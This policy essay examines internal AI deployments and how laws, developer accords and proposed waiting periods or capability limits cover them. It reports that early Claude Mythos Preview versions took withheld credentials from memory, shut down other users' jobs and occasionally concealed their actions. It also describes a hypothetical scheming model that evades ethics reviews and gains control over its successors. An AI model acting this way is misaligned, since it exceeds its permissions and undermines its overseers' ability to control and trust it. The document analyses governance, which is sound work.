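# Internal AI deployments outside shared oversight in agreements among developers and states

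## What internal deployment is and what parties to an agreement share

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by or within the organisation that developed it, including by other AI systems there. The term applies whether or not the organisation ever releases the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose models, sell access to some of them, and usually use the newest ones for their own coding and research first. Customers and outside researchers can try a model and publish what they find once it is on sale, but not while only the company's staff have access to it.

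The parties to an AI safety agreement, which may be developers or states, usually accept some form of shared oversight. This means scrutiny that all of them have agreed to and that they carry out jointly, on each other, or through an outside body. A party that uses its best model only in-house may be able to hide that model from the others, who would then have promises only about the models they can see.

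Researchers define internal deployment slightly differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, counts a system as internally deployed when it is available exclusively to the organisation that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words but adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which excludes tools still being built. The word "exclusively" is a problem for anyone drafting an agreement, because a company can sell a model and keep a version with the safety filters off for its own staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes such versions in "internal use", which makes its definition the safer one for an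 agreement.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical report on the model, gives unusually exact dates. Anthropic opened a first early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, at least a day after a small testing group got access, and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, it gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, because it had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

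Staff could start using earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This time Anthropic held the model back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. For instance, the team replayed a week of real internal coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The team found no coherent misaligned goals, and internal use went ahead.

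Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Early versions read the memory of running programs to obtain login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it took down similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic admitted that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use after the review. Anthropic's explanation is that its automated audits cannot easily imitate long sessions on networked computers. If that is right, a short test before internal use will miss some important behaviour, which staff will then discover while using the model.

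Anthropic did give the model to external testers, including government organisations, and let some pilot users try earlier versions. But Anthropic chose them, and it is the only source for the February date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about a later delay at the company, argues that outsiders cannot audit any developer's internal calendar. The post also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company held Mythos back from February to June. So the interval is six weeks or about four months, depending on which event ends it.

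Other intervals between internal use and release vary a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. According to Delaney and colleagues, the public record shows only that outside evaluators had three weeks with GPT-5, and the internal period may have been longer. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily but which it did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as rating it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a later model in the Mythos line.

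### How an internal model differs from a released one

The first difference is configuration. Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Inside the company, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. These versions have legitimate uses. Anthropic, for example, used one to measure how much Mythos Preview could help people write virology protocols, because refusals would have spoiled the results. Stix and colleagues suspect that internal safeguards tend to be weaker, since safeguards often reduce capability somewhat and the company has no customers to reassure about internal use. They call this speculative because outside evidence is lacking.

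Internal and external deployments also differ in access. A customer reaches a model through a metered and logged interface with few permissions. An in-house model may be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs, and staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, reports that the company ran Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, including in applications that use computing resources, but without permission to manage access controls. Anthropic examined six routes to serious harm, including poisoned training data for future models and a copy of the model running persistently inside the company without authorisation. It concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the six.

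Staff can ask an internal model occasional questions, give it part of a project, or let it run a whole project as they would a colleague. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and safeguards, in some settings without frequent human involvement. AI research is the use with the most far-reaching effects because its results feed into the next model. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release, because what a company does in-house today determines which products exist later, and when. An agreement that covers only products therefore leaves out the earlier internal work that shapes them.

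### Two threat scenarios

The Apollo primer describes two ways unsupervised internal deployment could go badly. In the first, a company hands its AI research to its own models and loses control of them. A capable model speeds up the research, which yields a better model to take over the work, and the loop repeats. In a rough calculation, Stix and colleagues let algorithmic efficiency (the performance a developer gets from a fixed amount of computation) grow as E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ, with t in years. They take k = 3 as the present pace and suppose that the internal model raises it to 9. Solving 9ᵗ = 3 gives t = ½, so a year's progress at the present pace would take six months. The primer calls this tripling the rate of progress, but tripling the yearly factor only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would need k = 27 and would shrink the year to four months. Anthropic's own policy also sets its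 threshold for automated research at a doubling, with two years of progress compressed into one. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Speed alone would leave staff less time to examine each model before it joins the loop. The danger grows if one of those models is scheming, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the primer's example, the company tells a model to improve AI research, and the model learns to quietly get around obstacles such as ethics reviews and legal checks because doing so produces results. Pleased with the results, the staff give it more computing power and autonomy. By the time anyone notices, the model may have influence over its successors' training that people cannot easily take back.

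The authors offer this as a hypothetical. The Mythos Preview incidents match one step of it, in which the model works around obstacles. In rare cases (under 0.001% of interactions), early versions also tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic did not find a stable goal of the model's own, which is the element the scenario most depends on. It was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means. This is somewhat reassuring, but the assessment comes from the developer, and by August the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported.

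In the second scenario, the models do as people tell them, and a few people gain far too much power. A company executive and a handful of trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model. They use it for persuasion, planning or cyber operations, perhaps drifting into this from harmless uses. Ordinary corporate abuse needs many employees, who leave a paper trail, but here AI systems do their work. Stix and colleagues describe how this could end in a coup, as well as a slower version in which a government comes to depend on the company for critical strategic operations without anyone having planned it.

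The secrecy in this story depends on the disputable assumption that the company could make its leap almost entirely through better software, with no new hardware for outsiders to notice. If rapid progress required many more chips, purchases and construction would reveal it. An agreement would also need to address the two scenarios differently. In the loss-of-control case, a party may declare everything honestly and still be wrong about its own model, so somebody has to examine the model. In the power-grab case, the party has a motive to hide the model.

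### Why some secrecy is legitimate

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of their internal work from the public, most plainly security, but also trade secrets. Delaney and colleagues want much fuller reporting than the law requires, but still recommend that developers describe their defences against malicious insiders only in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description could guide such an insider. Anthropic cut passages from its risk update that might have aided misuse or exposed commercially sensitive information. It let its technical staff read the full text, and promised to share it with some external reviewers and to ask reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate.

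The fact that a model is unfinished is a weaker reason for withholding information about it than it may seem. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates as routine research. A public notice for every such version would be hard to justify. But staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work, and when a model is used that much, calling it "exploratory" describes the company's release plans and gives little information about risk. All these reasons for withholding material from the public are much weaker reasons for withholding it from an overseer who is bound to confidentiality.

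### Four kinds of arrangement

What an agreement can do about internal models depends on what its parties share. They may share information by telling others which internal models they have. They may share access by letting others examine those models directly. Or they may share decisions by accepting a common rule or someone else's authority over what they do next.

Developers have mostly used voluntary accords to share information. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company still decided for itself what to do about the results. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries also share decisions, through common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic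 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support; the difficulty is competition law.

A contract between a developer and an evaluator gives the evaluator access to the developer's model, but the developer normally still decides whether to deploy it. The testers of Mythos Preview could run the model themselves. Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer for a period, would see more. Rival developers are not parties to the contract and learn only what it allows the evaluator to publish.

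Laws bind every developer they cover, whether or not it consents, and current laws mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on that risk, by default every three months. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice are expected to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Kwon and Casper point out that the two American laws require summaries of risk but provide no independent way to verify them. A law also applies only within its jurisdiction.

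Agreements between states could share decisions across that border. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on Amodei's proposal, sets out the levels of agreement he has in mind: a ban on clearly dangerous applications, joint testing of models before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which do the same in turn), and a broad slowdown or pause. He thinks a slowdown or pause is hardly achievable soon, because verification is difficult and a state might cheat. Testing before release would not by itself cover a model that nobody plans to release, but a limit on self-improvement would have to, because that work is internal by nature. When private companies hold the models, a government can vouch only for what it has learned from its own developers.

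### Exempt and undeclared deployments

Suppose a developer runs a powerful model only for its own research. If the agreement covers only models "placed on the market", the deployment is exempt because the agreement's wording excludes it, and the developer breaks no rule by not disclosing it. If the agreement covers every model that staff or other AI systems use, and the developer omits this one from its list, the deployment is undeclared. Both are uncovered deployments, meaning that shared oversight does not reach them, and they may look identical to the other parties.

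Exemptions and undeclared deployments need different remedies. Parties deal with an exemption by rewriting the clause, and more inspectors will not help while the clause permits the conduct. For undeclared deployments, they need detection. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because overseers need information about internal systems to act, but only oversight could compel its disclosure. Vague wording makes the two cases harder to tell apart, since a party caught with an unlisted model can claim that it read the clause differently. Better wording removes that excuse but adds to the work of detection, because a party could fail to declare any model it brings into scope.

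The parts of an agreement therefore follow a particular order. The parties first settle which models, uses and computing sites the agreement covers. Each party then declares which of these it has. Evaluators get access to the declared models and the people who work with them, and inspectors check that declared data centres run what their operators claim. The next step is to search for sites and models that no one declared. The last is to respond when a party refuses access or others suspect a breach. Mistakes in the early steps weaken the later ones. For example, an evaluator with excellent access still has no standing to ask about a model that the agreement doesn't cover.

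## How internal deployments fall outside an agreement's scope

Suppose a developer trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and never releases it. The company gives the model to software agents that design and run AI experiments, and engineers fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the results every week. The developer earns well over $500 million a year, has staff in California, New York and the European Union, and hides nothing. Whether this deployment is exempt depends on a few words in the texts that bind the company, and drafters can easily exempt such a model by accident.

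The example is a useful test for five texts. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act are laws. New York's governor signed the final, amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a bill that two senators introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is the only one of the five that developers signed together. The laws are relevant because anyone drafting an agreement would probably copy their definitions.

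Kwon and Casper compared the three laws and the bill in January 2026 and found three gaps. The first, which they call "scope ambiguity", is that it is unclear whether duties apply to internal use at all. The second is static compliance, where a developer assesses a model at fixed moments although it keeps changing. The third is information asymmetry, because regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. They trace all three gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops something before selling it and that the risk comes from customers' use.

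### Duties that begin at release

The simplest way to leave out internal models is to attach duties to a model's release. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party". A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The example model never reaches a third party, so its developer never has to publish the report. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definition.

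Both laws still cover the model in the example through other provisions, because a large developer's duties to manage catastrophic risk and send the state confidential summaries extend to "the internal use of its frontier models". An August 2025 draft of SB 53 appears to have gone further. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) outlines the draft and lists a provision on publishing assessments of internal use.

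Both laws require developers to conduct a review before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper's main objection to the laws' wording is that neither defines "extensively". The objection is right but narrow, because the word limits only this review. The duties to manage internal risk and to send summaries apply to internal use of any extent. A developer could postpone the review for months by arguing that its use was not yet extensive, but it would still have to summarise any assessment it had already made, though it would have little to summarise if it had assessed very little.

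The federal bill has no separate duties for internal use. It bans developers from deploying a system without complying, but defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban does not cover the example model. The bill's duty to take part in government evaluation is wider. Anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" must hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a system for internal research. But officials cannot request these materials if they don't know the system exists. A company could run a powerful internal model in breach of this duty for years, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

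The RAISE Act partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to identify the company's models.

A voluntary scheme that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 also depends on release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as a prerelease review for models that the order designates as "covered frontier models". A developer has no reason to submit a model that it does not plan to release.

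### When internal use counts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers internal use less directly. It has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A company puts a system into service when, among other things, it supplies the system "for own use", and Kwon and Casper take this to include a developer's own operations. For models, the Act's scope clause lists only placing on the market, which a developer that keeps its model in-house does not do in the ordinary sense. But according to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The example model runs inside agents with tools and network access, so the Act would cover it this way.

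One weakness of this reading is that a recital guides interpretation but cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it serves purely internal processes, so long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ calculations, so the example model should remain covered, but Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries are untested. A developer that ran its agents only from American offices would also have a better case for being outside the Act.

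Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in operational use count as placed on the market. Later they write that European regulators will not get detailed reports on internal models, because the EU's Code of Practice ties those reports to placing a model on the market. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the recital works as they think, the reporting requirement should also cover most internal models in operational use.

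### Research exemptions in the existing texts

The EU Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system is placed on the market or put into service. If a company's own use counts as putting a system into service, this exemption ends when the agents start work. Another exemption covers systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think it covers, for instance, a model that safety researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. They think systems used to speed up commercial model development should not qualify, because that is product work.

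A developer would presumably reply that its agents do only AI research, which is a science. Under the words "sole purpose", that reply would fail if the same system also fixed bugs in the company's products. It would be stronger if the company kept a separate system only for research.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no general research exemption for companies, but their definitions of "deploy" exclude third-party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities, which matters little here because few universities could afford to train a frontier model.

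### Assessments that go out of date

Companies keep a released product fairly stable because customers depend on it. Inside the company, engineers can tune a model on private code, connect it to other models and split it into variants, and no release marks when it has become something different. Kwon and Casper have this kind of drift in mind when they criticize static compliance.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer sets its own criteria for when it has "substantially modified" a model. Kwon and Casper worry that it could call every weekly change immaterial. The problem is worse than they suggest for internal models, because the criteria determine when a developer must publish a new transparency report, and it must publish one only when it deploys a model externally. The developer in the example could admit that it had transformed its internal model and still have nothing to report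 until its next periodic summary, unless its own safety framework promised more. If summaries were quarterly, it would go through about thirteen weekly versions between them.

The Code of Practice is better on paper, because it requires signatories to update their assessments when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains new tools or more computing power at inference. However, the developer judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety justification, and it can judge each small change on its own. A drafter could prevent this by measuring change from the last assessed version instead of the previous week's version, so that many small changes would count as one large one.

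Testing only the final checkpoint (the last saved version of a model) misses earlier checkpoints that staff may already be using. The Mythos Preview incidents involving login credentials came from early versions, and a test of the finished model cannot show what an earlier version did. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a related weakness, because they define a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10²⁶ calculations. Read literally, the example model was not yet a frontier model during the first third of its training run. Both laws do count later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer cannot reset the count by calling each week's version a new model. An agreement that listed models by name would leave that loophole open.

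### Companies and places left out

The internal-use duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A California State Assembly list of amendments includes this limit. It reasonably spares small firms, but revenue is an odd test for internal deployment because a company that never sells its model may have hardly any. A laboratory funded by investors could run the example model and have few duties to California beyond reporting incidents and making truthful statements. Kwon and Casper's comparison does not mention this effect.

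The two laws count affiliates when they add up revenue, but they do not define "third party". A developer that passes the model to a sister company under the same parent could claim both that it did not deploy the model, because the sister company is not a third party, and that the sister company's use is not the developer's own internal use. If a partner outside the group receives the model mainly to evaluate it, the developer has not deployed it, and the partner's work is not the developer's internal use either. The partner may have no duties of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that companies that only use or host other people's models are not frontier developers. An agreement could avoid both problems by covering use by anyone a party gives the model to and expressly naming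 affiliates.

Geographic limits exclude fewer internal deployments than it might seem. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The example model would meet this geographic test if engineers in a Manhattan office helped to develop it, even if no outsider in the state ever used it. Davis Wright Tremaine summarises the Act as covering developers who make their models available in New York, which is narrower than the statute because it suggests that a model must be released.

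### National security and military use

Governments tend to want exemptions for their own security work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk to exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government." The laws still cover the model, but the developer's assessment can omit that class of risk. If the developer used the example model on a classified government contract, it could try to leave that work out of its summaries. Neither law's definitions make clear whether a contractor's work counts as federal activity. Both laws also let developers cut passages from published documents to protect national security. The developer must then describe and justify the cuts as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years.

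Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A system used by both a defence ministry and a company's research department therefore stays in scope for the research.

National security exemptions would do more damage in an agreement among states than in domestic law. A rival's military deployment may be what the other parties fear most, and each state would decide for itself what counted as national security. The others could not check its claims without seeing the exempted work. But the most powerful states would probably refuse to join an agreement with no exemption. One compromise is to exempt particular uses while keeping the model in scope, so that a state could conceal what its armed forces do with a model but would still have to declare that the model exists.

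### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the text "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

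The signatories accepted four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models and makes sure that they do not break into technical systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

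According to the long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), monitoring takes place "during training and deployment". The Accord's four layers define neither term. If deployment includes use by a company's own staff and agents, the phrase covers all of a model's training and use. If it means what it does in California and New York, a model that has finished training but has no outside users is in neither stage. The example model is probably still covered, because engineers never stop training it. A company that stopped training its model but kept using it would have a stronger case for exemption, even though stopping training does not make the model safe. The Accord also addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", which a determined lawyer could read as excluding a company that only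 trains them.

The monitoring clause is also weak in the subjects it covers. It mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the words "areas like" leave room for others, but it does not mention automated AI research, which is the example model's full-time work.

None of the four layers lets one signatory check another. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company's own auditor reports to that company's board. The companies will meet to develop standards and best practices, but Google, for example, gains no right to ask whether Anthropic has an undisclosed model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, fairly sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories have made the same promise, but they share neither information nor access.

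CNA (2026) reported that the companies and administration officials set milestones on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. The reported milestones do not specify which models the agreement covers.

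The Accord's membership is also incomplete. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models. CNA's December list has SpaceX where the Accord has xAI, presumably because of changes in Elon Musk's group of companies. An agreement meant to last should state whether it binds parent companies, subsidiaries and successors.

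### The example under all five texts

The table assumes the case described at the start, in which a large developer has staff in all three places, never releases the model, and fine-tunes it every week.

| Text | Does it cover the model? | What does a weekly change trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, through the duties on "internal use" | Nothing before the next periodic summary |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, if some of the work happens in New York | Nothing before the next periodic summary |
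| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Arguably, if officials know to ask; the ban on deployment does not apply | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the company uses the model in the EU | A new assessment, if the developer considers the change material |
| White House Accord | Probably, as a model still in training | Continued monitoring by the company itself |

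This coverage is better than Kwon and Casper's summary might suggest, but it is fragile. If the developer's revenue falls below $500 million, the internal-use duties in both state laws no longer apply to it. Stopping fine-tuning would weaken the case for applying the Accord, and keeping the agents out of its European offices would do the same for the EU Act. None of these changes would make the model less capable, and the developer could make the last two within a week.

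### A narrower exemption for research

There is a good case for exempting some research. Safety researchers train models to deceive or cheat to learn how to catch this behaviour, and others study models' internal workings. If every such experiment needed its own assessment and filing, researchers would run fewer of them, an effect Kwon and Casper warn about. Exemptions can also help oversight. Because SB 53 does not treat access for evaluation as deployment, a developer can give outside testers an unreleased model without publishing the report that a deployment would require.

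An exemption for research could also cover automated AI research. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. A system would come into scope if the organisation relied on its work, if it had access to sensitive infrastructure, or if it ran with reduced safeguards. The last condition should not be used by itself, because it would also cover models deliberately made to misbehave, which a research exemption ought to protect. They also discuss a limit on total inference, the computation spent running the model. A short experiment would stay under such a limit, while agents running continuously would soon exceed it. Overseers could verify total inference more easily than a statement of purpose, but it is a crude measure, because some harmless jobs use a lot of inference and a dangerous one might use little.

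A drafter could combine these ideas in an exemption for experiments that study a model in an isolated environment and use less than a stated amount of inference. Nobody could use the model's output to train or alter another model, or rely on it for other work. A developer would not have to assess and report each exempt experiment, but would still have to list any model above the agreement's size threshold.

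Most of the benefit would remain. A team could probe a deceptive model without filing paperwork for every run, and outside testers would keep their access. The example model would fail the conditions, since its results go straight into its own next version and the company relies on them. The burden would fall mainly on safety researchers whose experiments need heavy inference or whose results improve the training of a later model, because they would have to file like everyone else.

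## Rules that limit internal use: waiting periods and capability limits

Existing texts mainly require developers to assess and report risks, so an agreement could fully cover the model in that example and still let its developer use it freely. By late 2026 there were three proposals for limiting internal use itself. A waiting period would keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time after training. A capability limit would stop developers from going past a measured level of ability until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. The third proposal would have developers move resources away from the riskiest research once AI systems had automated enough of it.

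### How a waiting period works

Waiting periods respond to a worry about how fast AI is advancing. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. On 30 November, he listed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. Anthropic began its own 14-day waiting period, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. According to a hostile article, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows the self-improvement loop and gives people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one.

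For 14 days after training ends, Anthropic will not apply the model to research "aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models", in the words of The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Read literally, this leaves out checkpoints that staff use before training finishes. If the wait applies only once and engineers fine-tune the model every week, every later improvement enters research without a wait. An agreement could require a separate wait for each saved version, so that research agents always ran on a version at least two weeks old.

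The rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier", which could mean a model better than the developer's own previous best or better than anyone's. The second meaning would let a developer in second place immediately use a much-improved model to develop its successor. It would also require each developer to know how good its rivals' unreleased models were, so the developer's own previous best is the more practical test. Drafters would also need to cover derivatives. Otherwise a developer could train a smaller model on the new model's outputs and use it for the same research without waiting, because the smaller model would not advance the frontier.

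The two-week wait applies only to research on future models. Tech Trenches reports that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and the rule does not stop staff from using the model for ordinary product code. Staff can therefore watch the model at work for two weeks before using it for capability research, which is useful because the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only in monitored use. But the wait does not contain the model, which could still steal credentials during a routine coding job on the second day.

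Anthropic sets the length of its own waiting period and may lengthen it over time. Under the proposed law, as Freedom Bunker describes it, a qualified agency could extend the period. Tech Trenches describes another Anthropic document, a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress in October, under which officials would have had much less power. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. According to the same post, the speed limit has no bill text or sponsor yet.

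### What waiting costs

A developer that waits does not stand still, because its staff can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, and the wait lasts d days. The new model could have done the same work in d/r days, so the next generation arrives later by

delay = d − d/r = d(1 − 1/r).

If the new model speeds research up by a quarter (r = 1.25), a 14-day wait delays the next model by about three days and a 90-day wait delays it by 18. If the new model doubles research speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The delay is longer when the model speeds research up more, which is desirable in a rule meant to limit the pace of development. The calculation assumes that only research speed determines when the next model is ready.

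The waiting period also limits how many times a year one generation of models can help build the next, however good the models become. The limit is about 26 times with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and four very large improvements might be more dangerous than 26 small ones.

The one outside measurement of how fast the loop runs comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that Anthropic let in to study its research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Several models contributed to that doubling, so the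 gain from one model to the next was presumably smaller, and waiting 14 days would set Anthropic back little.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model (the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He says the time let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, a broader restriction on use than the 14-day rule.

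Outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its share listing, that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, believes the schedule really did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is indirect evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show what Anthropic did with the time.

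### The comparison with SALT

In the September essay, Amodei offered the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles, as a model for a speed limit between states. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, replies that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The column sees a better comparison in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other states could not detect them from a distance.

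The objection is strong against a limit on the rate of progress. A waiting period partly avoids it, because the parties need to know when training ended and what the model did afterwards, rather than measure a rate. Satellites cannot show either, so a state would still need inspectors or records from inside the company.

### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so they propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they "progress beyond" each of a series of capability thresholds. Such limits would apply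 to a model whether or not anyone outside the company could use it. However, "progress beyond" could refer to training a model or to using it, and an agreement would have to specify which.

The two men would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability p. Evaluators take the logarithm of the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, average these over N tokens and reverse the sign:

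L = −(1/N) Σ ln p, and perplexity = eᴸ.

A lower L means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among 2.7 tokens, and that of the model at 0.76 was equivalent to an even choice among 2.1.

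Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He admits that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. This is the best argument for a general measure, since nobody can write a specific test for an unforeseen ability, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone knows where to set the limit.

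Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Developers use different test texts, and a model can get better at hard tasks by reasoning step by step without its perplexity falling. A developer could therefore keep its base model within the limit and still make its internal research agents much more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity values come from its internal code, so third parties cannot verify them. A shared test text would help, but developers would then have a reason to score badly on it, for example by submitting a weaker version of the model.

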